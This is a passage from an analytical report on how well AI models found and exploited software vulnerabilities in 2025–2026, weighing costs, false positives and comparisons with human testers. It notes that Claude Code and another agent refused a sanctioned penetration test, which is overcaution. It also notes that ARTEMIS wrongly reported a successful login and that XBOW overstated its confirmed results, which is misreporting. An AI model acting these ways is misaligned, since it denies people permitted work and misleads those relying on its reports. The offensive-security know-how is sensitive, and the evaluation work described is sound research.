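Epoch AI looked for the same effect on a larger scale. It counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, focusing on companies that had used Mythos through Project Glasswing. The number was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to grow, because organisations often publish a flaw some time after they find it.

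The sharp rise in serious flaws shows that AI doesn't find only trivial ones, as some have complained. But Mythos may not have caused the rise, because the companies received the model and Anthropic's credits for using it at the same time, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more money. If spending on searches had risen 3.6-fold and each dollar had found as many flaws as before, the May figure would have been the same without any improvement in the models. In practice, the easy flaws are found first, so spending would have had to rise by more than that, and with $100 million available, it may well have.

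The count also lacks a comparison group. If similar organisations outside Project Glasswing saw their numbers rise just as steeply, neither Mythos nor Anthropic's credits could be the main cause.

There are signs of a wider rise. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that security reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024, and that their quality was higher than ever. He dated the change to about March, a month before the Mythos announcement. Submissions to the Zero Day Initiative were up 450 per cent on the previous year, and Childs attributed the crowd at his contest to researchers using AI to find bugs and write up their entries. Most of these people can't have had Mythos and were using models that anyone could buy, which suggests that public models had become good enough, and familiar enough, for many more people to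 start looking for bugs.

Only a controlled comparison on a fixed budget would show how much of a model's success comes from its ability and how much from the money spent. Maintainers would have to judge the findings without knowing which model had produced them, and the measure would be the number of confirmed serious flaws per dollar.

Repeating the test at several budgets would show whether the older model matched the new one when more money was spent on it. If it did, the new model's only advantage would be that it is cheaper. That would matter to an attacker with a small budget, but the maintainers of a program like OpenSSL would care more about flaws that the older model never found at any budget.

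Nobody has published that experiment for Mythos, but Anthropic has reported something similar. In the company's private test on OSS-Fuzz projects, Carlini and colleagues gave three models one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the next. Mythos caused 595 in those two grades, a little more than twice as many as either older model. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither of the others did.

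This comparison fixes the number of attempts, and an attempt by Mythos may have cost more. Mozilla announced 22 Firefox vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 and 271 with Mythos, about twelve times as many. If the better model accounts for a factor of about two, as the comparison suggests, most of the rest of the increase came from searching more of the browser, more often, with a team that had learned how to do it.

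## How much the models do alone, and at what cost

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described the company's own system for finding vulnerabilities as autonomous, much as Goldman had described Sybil. The work involves choosing a program, searching it, confirming that a suspected flaw is real, judging how serious it is, writing a fix and reporting it all to the program's maintainers. A system may do one of these jobs alone and be nearly useless at the next, so "autonomous" can cover very different amounts of work.

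In the best-documented cases from 2026, models did most of the work of finding vulnerabilities and a growing share of the work of confirming them, while people still chose which programs to search and sent the reports.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI published the largest case on 4 November 2026. In October, its agents searched the Linux kernel and produced working exploits and draft patches for 948 distinct vulnerabilities, using about $1.2 million worth of model time. All 948 are local privilege escalations, which let someone with a limited account on a machine take complete control of it. The model was GPT-6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI released the model to a small group of approved customers the day after publishing the results.

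The fullest account of the numbers is in Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the system analysed | 2,308 |
| Flaws that it could trigger on a test machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits for taking control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The test machines ran a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on, so each of the 948 flaws passed a much harder test than causing a crash, and few can be false positives. About three-quarters of the 2,308 possible flaws could be triggered, but the agents may well have dropped weaker suspicions before that count, which would make the success rate less remarkable.

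Press reports exaggerated how many of the flaws had been fixed. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, wrote at first that OpenAI had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, but later explained that the agents had drafted patches for people to review. After OpenAI had spent ten days running the system and analysing the results, the kernel contained fixes for only 61 of the 948 flaws. Developers were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. These 299 are the "third of the flaws" that Fadilpašić (2026) mentions in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

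It is hard to tell how many of the flaws were already known before the run. Radar Digital notes that the three figures partly reflect independent work by Linux developers, who had found some of the same flaws. But some of the public discussion may have begun with OpenAI's reports. If the three groups don't overlap, 545 flaws, or 57 per cent, had not been fixed, brought close to a fix or publicly discussed when the ten days ended. OpenAI's agents were probably the first to find between 545 and 948 of the flaws. Unless the agents could read the public discussions, they also independently discovered the flaws that others had found first.

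### Choosing where to look

People chose the kernel as the target, and the agents then chose which parts of it to read closely, according to Leong. In AISLE's first experiment with small models, Fort had chosen the code to examine himself. OpenAI's agents had to find the right places among millions of lines, and they did so hundreds of times.

Other researchers gave their systems far more direction. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, a system that searches commercial Windows software for flaws without its source code. People give SLYP a program, a list of the points where outsiders can send requests to that program, and a description of the kind of flaw to look for. SLYP then works out whether such a flaw exists, where it is and how to trigger it. This is still discovery, because nobody tells SLYP that a flaw exists, but an expert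 has already narrowed the search a good deal.

An earlier kernel discovery, made with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, depended even more on a person's preparation. Sean Heelan, a specialist, had chosen a file-sharing component he knew well and had already found several flaws in it himself. He explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he wanted to see whether o3 could find them too. The model found a new flaw, which was a zero-day.

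In one case a model helped to choose which program to search. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a real flaw in six hours with two free models. He wanted important software that thousands of experts had not already searched, which ruled out Linux. Google's Gemini suggested plugins for WordPress, which many websites run on, and Otto chose one with more than 40,000 active installations. Part of an expert's skill is knowing where flaws are likely to be, and a free model supplied some of that knowledge here.

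### Searching and confirming

Lee and colleagues tested searching and confirming separately, with very different results. They used 20 Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions that outsiders could reach. SLYP found all 64. With their default tools, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. Both are general coding agents that anyone can buy. The best conventional analysis program found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

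The agents then had to prove their findings by crashing the real program. SLYP did this in 67.5 per cent of cases, while Codex and Claude Code never did. When the researchers gave those two agents SLYP's tools for examining and debugging Windows programs, they became competitive. So the ordinary agents could already reason about the flaws but lacked the right tools. The researchers had written about 8,700 lines of code for those tools, and counts of autonomous finds leave out that human work.

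Outside the benchmark, SLYP has found 39 zero-days in Windows. Microsoft has assigned CVE numbers to 23 of them and paid $203,000 in rewards. Schneier predicted that AI would soon be able to find flaws in commercial products without their source code. These payments are good evidence that it now can, at least when experts tell it what kind of flaw to look for.

Researchers at Arizona State University had similar success with commercially available models. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which have received CVE numbers so far. The team is still disclosing the rest, so the 200 crashes can't yet be counted as 200 vulnerabilities. They also found flaws in the core of Apple's operating system, including one in a closed-source driver. Apple had already fixed some of the others in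 the version on its devices, which is newer than the code it publishes.

Bajaj and colleagues describe a kernel flaw that had been in the networking code for more than four years. Continuous fuzzing and several rounds of review had missed it because it appears only when two unrelated operations happen at almost the same moment. An agent identified which functions belonged together and pointed a fuzzer at them. With that guidance, the fuzzer eventually caused a crash. The agent then worked out the cause without human help, over several hours and many failed attempts.

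Heelan's o3 could not run anything, so he had to pick the real flaw out of its many false reports himself. Agents that test their own ideas now do much of that sorting, but without such testing, many of the reports are still noise. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. Some of the others may have been duplicates or harmless bugs, so this isn't a false-positive rate, but it gives an idea of what maintainers would receive if nobody checked the findings first.

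The security company Echo published more detailed figures in November. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the same three open-source projects and the same scaffold. The models produced 446 findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo removed repeats, false positives, behaviour that the projects had documented, and flaws that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Echo therefore removed nearly three-quarters of the findings, though again not all of those were wrong.

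Otto did most of the work himself, following the models' instructions. He installed the plugin and searched its code for terms he didn't understand, treating them "like directions on a map". An outside company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of his report, and the flaw received a CVE number. It could let an attacker make a logged-in administrator's browser carry out unwanted changes to a site.

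His experience fits the prediction by Schneier, Adkins and Evron that people with modest skills would start to find flaws that once required a specialist. But it is one success, in a plugin that few experts had examined, and a reporter who had found nothing would probably not have written the article. A more informative test would give 50 beginners the same six hours and count how many found a flaw.

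### Judging severity

Models are worse at judging how serious a flaw is than at finding it. In Echo's study, they rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical, and automated testing confirmed 31 at High. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), Echo's press release in IT Business Net, says that only 26 per cent "held up at that severity", but that is a share of all 121 issues. Of the 55 that the models rated High or Critical, 56 per cent held up, which is much better than the press release suggests.

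The disagreements could be extreme. GLM-5.3 rated one issue Critical and Mythos rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo tested the issue, which was in a package that developers download more than 350 million times a month, and rated it Low. Maintainers had also told Galea Curmi and Wilde that models' ratings were usually too high, although Anthropic's paid contractors mostly agreed with Mythos Preview's ratings.

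A working exploit is better evidence than a rating because it proves that an attacker could take control. The Arizona State team still needed a person's help to build one. Its agent tried and failed for two days to exploit the networking flaw. A human expert then saw how an unrelated part of the kernel could help, and the agent completed most of the remaining steps with some further guidance. Google awarded $10,000 for the result. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a well-protected Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps.

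That conclusion is true of Claude Opus 4.6, the model they used for the kernel, but newer models are better at writing exploits. Anthropic reported in April that Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. By October, OpenAI's agents were producing hundreds of Linux kernel exploits. OpenAI says a sample of them contained at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. Agents may still fail to exploit some flaws, including ones like the Arizona State team's, but some kernel exploits no longer require an expert.

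An exploit doesn't fully establish a flaw's severity, which also depends on how many machines are exposed and, for a local flaw, how hard it would be for an attacker to get the required account. Maintainers usually know more about these factors, and their ratings remain the best available. Mozilla classified 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found as high severity, according to OpenAI's announcement. Mozilla's ratings are stronger evidence than the model's own ratings would have been.

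### Writing fixes and sending reports

OpenAI's agents drafted a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but the company's researchers review the results before sending them to Linux's maintainers. By early November OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports, starting with the most critical. It planned to handle the rest with its partners in Patch the Planet, the programme in which OpenAI and engineers from Trail of Bits check findings before maintainers see them.

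The drafts need checking. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 38 per cent of one simple agent's patches and 46 per cent of another's were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. Bressers (2026) interviewed a co-author of a later study of AI-written patches, and the interview's title, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, suggests a similar failure rate. If 38 to 50 per cent of OpenAI's drafts were wrong, roughly 360 to 470 patches would be bad. GPT-6 Cyber is much newer than the models in Zhang's study and probably does better, but OpenAI's count of generated patches can't show by how much.

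People also sent the reports in every case here. Those sent to the kernel's maintainers add to a queue that has already grown. TechSpot (2026) reports that recent kernel releases fix nearly 2,000 CVEs each, up from about 500. A model could easily write and send such reports itself, but a person should do it so that someone can answer the maintainers' questions and take responsibility for mistakes.

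### Whether different searches find the same flaws

In Echo's most quoted result, 100 of its 121 issues were found by only one of the three models, 20 by two, and one by all three. Echo warned that a defender who relies on one model could miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has complained of nearly the opposite. In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, he said that if you find a flaw with AI, "100 other people also found it". He stopped treating flaws found with AI as secrets because so many people were reporting the same ones, and reporters using a private list can't see that someone else has already reported a flaw. The 299 flaws from OpenAI's run that were under public discussion partly support him.

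Both can be right, because Echo compared three searches of each project, while Torvalds sees the results of a great many searches of one very popular program. Suppose a single scan has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. Two scans will both find it only once in 400 pairs, so comparing two scans will show almost no overlap. But if 100 people scan the program, about five will find the flaw, and four of their reports will be duplicates that waste the maintainers' time.

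Echo's figures probably also exaggerate how different the models are. Two runs of the same model don't find the same flaws, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if Echo had run one model three times. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, which compared many more set-ups on one codebase, only 14 per cent of the flaws were found by just one model, compared with 83 per cent in Echo's. Some of Echo's 121 "potential issues" may also be mistakes, which different models are unlikely to share. The overlap among the 31 confirmed issues would be a better measure, but Echo didn't publish it.

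Echo sells a service that runs several models on the same code, so it benefits from this result, but its advice is still reasonable. When searches barely overlap, there are probably many more flaws that none of them found, and a second search is worth paying for. Running the same model again might work nearly as well as using a different one.

### The price of each flaw

OpenAI's run cost $1,279 in model use for each of the 948 flaws, which *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) rounds to "roughly $1,280". This figure covers the whole process, including possible flaws that led nowhere, so it answers one of the questions about Song's phrase "very low cost". The cost was about $700 for each of the 1,724 flaws that the agents could trigger, and about $2,200 for each new flaw if only the 545 that were not yet public or close to a fix count as new.

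OpenAI had already searched the kernel in July with GPT-5.6 Sol and found 166 exploitable flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. Bot Mutiny reports that the July and October runs used the same scaffold. Between the two, spending rose 2.4-fold and the number of flaws found rose 5.7-fold. At July's cost per flaw, the $1.21 million spent in October would have paid for about 390 flaws, and probably fewer, because the easy ones are usually found first. The kernel was also a harder target in October in one respect, because developers had spent three more months fixing and strengthening it.

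This comparison is the best public evidence so far against the argument that longer lists of flaws merely reflect bigger budgets or better scaffolds. The scaffold and the program were nearly the same, and the newer model found more than twice as many flaws per dollar. But OpenAI ran both searches and sets the prices of both models. The evidence would be stronger if the GPT-5.6 Sol search had also had a budget of $1.2 million, because some searches find little until they have examined a lot of code.

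Prices in other cases range from about $11 to $6,600.

| Search | Cost | Result | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, 2025 | $359,000 | 54 distinct planted flaws | about $6,600 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $513,690 | 166 exploitable kernel flaws | about $3,100 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $1.21 million | 948 exploitable kernel flaws | $1,279 |
| Echo, November 2026 | $355 | 31 issues confirmed as High | about $11 |

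Most of this range comes from differences in the work. The DARPA figure covers seven teams' overlapping searches. Echo searched three much smaller projects and tested its findings with proofs of concept, while OpenAI searched a kernel of more than 30 million lines and required an exploit that worked against the kernel's defences. The table is therefore not evidence that Echo's method is a hundred times more efficient.

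In Echo's study, searching for vulnerabilities cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos produced the most findings that passed validation, but GLM-5.3 found some that Mythos had missed. GLM-5.3 was the worst of the three at judging what an attacker could actually exploit. A cheap model can therefore shift some of the work to whoever has to check its reports. An attacker might not mind, since he loses little when an exploit fails, but a volunteer maintainer would.

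None of these prices includes people's work. OpenAI's $1.2 million is what a customer would pay for that much use of the model. It excludes the cost of training the model, the salaries of the engineers who built the system, any earlier versions of the system that failed, and the time that OpenAI's researchers and Linux's maintainers spend on review. Otto's search is the extreme case. The models were free, so all that went into it was six hours of his time, plus whatever the outside company spent on checking his report.

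Reviewing all 948 kernel flaws and their patches might add about $760,000, if each takes an experienced engineer a full day, at $800. That would raise the price of each flaw from $1,279 to about $2,080, which is still cheap for a flaw that gives complete control of a machine. Microsoft's rewards for SLYP's finds average about $5,200 each, and Google paid $10,000 for the one from Arizona State. Time is a bigger problem than money, because the agents' run and its analysis took ten days, while the review would take one engineer about four years.

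## How the models compare with human researchers

Mozilla judged Mythos to be as capable as the best human researchers, but nobody had tested those researchers on the same code for the same few weeks. Only automated systems competed in the DARPA final, so its results don't show how they compare with people either.

A model could be "better than humans" by working faster, costing less, reporting more real flaws, finding a harder flaw than any person could, finding new kinds of flaw, or judging better which flaws matter. The evidence for the models is strongest on speed. They also do well on cost and the number of real flaws reported, at least when someone else checks their reports. The evidence on the hardest flaws is mixed, and skilled people still seem to have better judgment.

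### ARTEMIS on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) is the most careful direct comparison. It compared ten professional penetration testers with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built. The researchers came from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI. The tests took place on a large research university's working computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work.

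ARTEMIS has a supervising model that divides up the work and starts helper agents, up to eight at once in this study. A separate part checks each finding before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mix of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

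Each flaw earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficulty more than an ordinary penetration test would. The table shows eight of the 15 ranked participants.

| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
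| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Tester 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Tester 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Tester 7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It came second on severity but third on difficulty and the number of valid findings, so its exact rank depends on the scoring. Each version ran only once, and the researchers say the sample was too small for statistical tests. ARTEMIS's five-point lead over Tester 2 could easily be luck.

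The difference in accuracy was larger. Only two of the testers' 71 reports were invalid, compared with seven of ARTEMIS's 22, even though it had checked its own findings first. In one case, it reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

Eight of the ten testers found a flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS missed it, partly because it could not work with a graphical interface. It found some minor faults in the same product, reported them and moved on, whereas the best testers tended to investigate further once they found something. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that the testers had abandoned because their browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, while one tester noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

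Lin and colleagues then told the GPT-5 version to look for four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With enough hints, it found all four. They concluded that its main weakness was recognising what to look for, not the technical work that followed.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as an average American tester's pay. The study's summary compares a professional at $60 an hour with the $18 GPT-5 version, which came seventh. If costs were even over the 16 hours, the second-place version cost about $66 per valid finding and the GPT-5 version about $30. At $60 an hour, the testers' findings would have cost about $87 each. ARTEMIS therefore had a modest cost advantage, but these figures exclude the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times.

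GPT-5 ranked seventh with the ARTEMIS scaffold, eleventh with Codex and last with CyAgent, which supports Fort's argument that the scaffold matters a great deal. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code and another agent refused the task.

The test was easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The time limit probably hurt the people more than the models, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. Many of the weaknesses were outdated software and weak passwords, so the study is weak evidence of whether people or models are better at finding zero-days in a program like OpenSSL.

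All the models in the study came out before the autumn of 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes the closest equivalent, a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. The researchers found that agents handle single stages of an attack well but lose track of passwords, access rights and routes when they move from one stage to the next. On one benchmark, the success rate across a whole test was 31 per cent. Irregular had described much the same weakness in 2025.

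The review also reports that Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks, while the best alternative did so in three. On the university's live network, Incalmo had stalled at an early stage and found nothing. The two tests may have used different versions of Incalmo, but the contrast is a good reason to be careful with laboratory results.

### Faster teams and fuller scores

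Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, held another direct comparison in November 2025. Teams with AI and teams without it worked on the same 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5 per cent, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than the best without it, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human. The best AI team solved 32.

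The result distinguishes speed from the ability to finish the hardest tasks. The AI teams included people, so the result doesn't compare models alone with humans. Teams that chose to use AI may also have been more skilled to begin with. Hack The Box benefits from the conclusion that human skill still matters.

By 2026, purely human teams were harder to find for comparison. In that year's main Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before, but the organisers had changed the challenges, and Pogorelec says the data can't show what caused the increase. The agents' own accounts earned only 4.6 per cent of the points.

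AI may help beginners more than experts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, describes research in which novices and people with technical training spent eight hours on hard hacking puzzles and found them very difficult, even with the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND says that people with no security expertise can now solve all of the puzzles with agents such as Claude Code. This is better evidence than Otto's single success that rare skills are becoming common, although every puzzle has a solution, while a real program may have no flaw that they can find.

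### XBOW's first place on HackerOne

In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outside hackers to report flaws. In August, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reported that the system had also led the global ranking for the second quarter. Waisman called this proof that AI could perform at the highest level of security research.

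The ranking mostly rewards quantity. HackerOne gives reputation points for the number and difficulty of the flaws a participant reports, so hundreds of modest flaws can outweigh a few exceptional ones. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that AI tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. XBOW scored about 17 out of 50 for impact.

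XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the status of 1,044 of the nearly 1,060 reports XBOW had submitted. Companies had accepted 433 of these and fixed 130. Another 158 were awaiting a decision, 208 repeated flaws that someone else had already reported, and 245 were informative only or did not apply. Some of the informative reports described real flaws of a kind that the company receiving the report had chosen to exclude. Still, these figures contradict the post's statement that companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

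XBOW also says that companies rated 296 of its reports high or critical over 90 days, out of 885 with a rating. But only 591 reports had been accepted or were awaiting a decision, so the 885 must include some duplicates or rejected reports.

The contest was also unequal, because XBOW had investors, specialist staff and software that picked promising targets from hundreds of thousands of possibilities, while many of its rivals were individuals. Its staff reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. In the summer of 2025, XBOW was ahead of every individual in volume but had not shown that it was cheaper. Its founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that running the system cost more than it earned in rewards.

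HackerOne soon separated individuals from companies on its leaderboard. Its *Hacking in the Age of AI* said that AI tools did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, but that individuals still found most of the high-impact ones worldwide. HackerOne depends on those individuals for its business, but it also has the reports to base that judgment on.

XBOW's most useful lesson may be to check what the models report. Dolan-Gavitt, the New York University professor, is also a leading figure at XBOW. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he warned against trusting language models "when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW therefore tests each finding with a separate checker, often an ordinary program with fixed rules.

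Claims that AI had caught up with people predate the ranking. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) compared XBOW with professionals on 104 tasks that testing firms wrote for the comparison. Three months later, Schneier wrote that AIs weren't very good at finding vulnerabilities yet. Both could be right, because de Moor's tasks were exercises in which success meant capturing a hidden piece of data.

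### A year of testing in three weeks

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, made the boldest claim about speed. Its chief product officer, Klarich (2026), wrote in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* that the newest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. He did not explain how he had measured a year's work, and the same post introduced a service that uses such models.

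Figures the company gave a month later make the claim more plausible. According to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), the company scanned more than 130 of its products and found 75 real flaws in about a month. It usually finds and discloses five to ten a month, so 75 would normally take it seven and a half to 15 months.

However, Klarich had written that hundreds of the company's best security engineers were assessing the models. If only 200 of them had worked on this full time for three weeks, that would be more than 11 years of human work. They probably didn't all work full time, but without knowing how many hours they worked, nobody can tell how much faster they were with the models than without them.

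Klarich told Axios that "these models aren't magic". The searches required extensive human expertise, and his team spent a lot of time on the scaffold. On average, about 30 per cent of the findings were false positives, close to the 32 per cent of ARTEMIS's reports that were invalid. In August, Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026) still described the company's human experts as "central to the process" of confirming findings and working out what an attacker could do with them.

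### Tasks measured in human hours

Researchers can also compare models with people indirectly, by finding out how long an expert needs for each task and then testing which tasks a model can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

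These results don't show that Mythos Preview is better than an expert. AISI estimated the 20 hours and did not test anyone against the model, and an expert might succeed more often than three times in ten. The network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

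Progress after that was quick. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, which the first version had failed to finish, in three of ten. The newest result, which Kovacs reported in December, is the defeat of AISI's hardest network, but it again measures the models against a built environment rather than against people.

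Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia, estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ten professionals helped to establish how long people need for the hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours across 291 tasks. When GPT-5.3 Codex could use five times as many tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

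A three-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need for the task, and the model may finish in minutes. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* describes one AISI task that took a human expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73. That is about 70 times faster, but it is a single task, chosen because the result was so impressive.

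Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, its founder, Peters (2025), recalled that in June 2025 he had put the best models' horizon at only six minutes. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, but the later trend allows about two in a year. Most of the difference probably comes from the method. Peters had given the models only one attempt at each task, and he considered his estimates of human working time a weakness.

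AISI's version requires success 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from eight months in November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, so AISI no longer had tasks long enough to find the model's limit. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, and on few of the longest ones.

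Together, these tests are strong evidence that models can do many well-defined jobs that take an expert a working day, and do them much faster and for very little money. They provide less evidence about jobs in which much of the work is deciding what to do.

### Hard flaws, new kinds of flaw and judgment

The old OpenBSD flaws are the best argument that models can find harder flaws than people can. Their age doesn't prove that no expert could have found them, because nobody knows how closely anyone had read those lines. People have also found Firefox flaws that Mythos had probably missed. Koo and GPT-5.5 found the same flaw, which is the closest to an equal result in the public record.

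There is little evidence that models are better than human researchers at finding new kinds of flaw, since Stenberg and Mozilla saw only familiar ones. The new techniques from OpenAI's Linux search were ways of exploiting flaws, and may have been new only to the experts the company consulted. Most human researchers never discover a new kind of flaw either, so the fair comparison would be with the few who have.

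Judgment covers two skills. One is understanding a program's purpose well enough to notice when the program does something else. In 2025, Prins told CyberScoop that loopholes in an application's workflow were very hard for AI to find, because the AI would need to understand the business around the application. If RunSybil's account is right, the GraphQL flaw that Sybil found a few months later was roughly of this kind. Klarich said that the newest models were especially good at understanding how applications work. The gap Prins described may therefore have narrowed.

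People's advantage looks more solid in the other skill, deciding what deserves attention. ARTEMIS reported minor faults but missed a critical one. The models in Echo's study overrated many of their findings, and Palo Alto Networks relied on its experts for this part of the work. Newer models may be better at it, but nobody has tested them against professionals on the same reports.

### What a fair contest would need

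A fair comparison would have people and models search the same programs, with neither side knowing of any flaws in them beforehand. Old flaws would be unsuitable because either side may remember the fixes. Planted flaws avoid that problem but may be easier to find or stranger than natural mistakes. The best target would be new code whose maker agreed to check every report without knowing whether a person or a model had sent it. The comparison should include both source code and running systems, since ARTEMIS and the OpenSSL searches tested quite different skills.

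Equal budgets are harder to define. If both sides get the same number of hours, a company could run a thousand agents against one person. If they get the same amount of money instead, the result depends on wages and token prices. At $60 an hour, two weeks of an average tester's time costs $4,800. At OpenAI's October price, the same sum would pay for finding between three and four exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. A contest should test whether a kernel specialist, who would cost more than an average tester, could find as many in two weeks. The models' budget would have to cover the people who build the scaffold and check the reports.

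The organisers would also have to specify which human researchers they were using for comparison. ARTEMIS beat the median tester, which is a much smaller achievement than beating Tester 1, and the few researchers who regularly find zero-days might not have entered a ten-hour study for $2,000. Each side should have many participants or many runs, so that luck doesn't decide the ranking.

A third group should consist of experts who use the models. Most of the top teams at Hack The Box already work this way, and so does Palo Alto Networks. Comparing how many serious flaws these experts find with how many the models find alone would show whether human skill still adds something and whether companies have much reason to pay for it.

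## Whether attackers or defenders gain first

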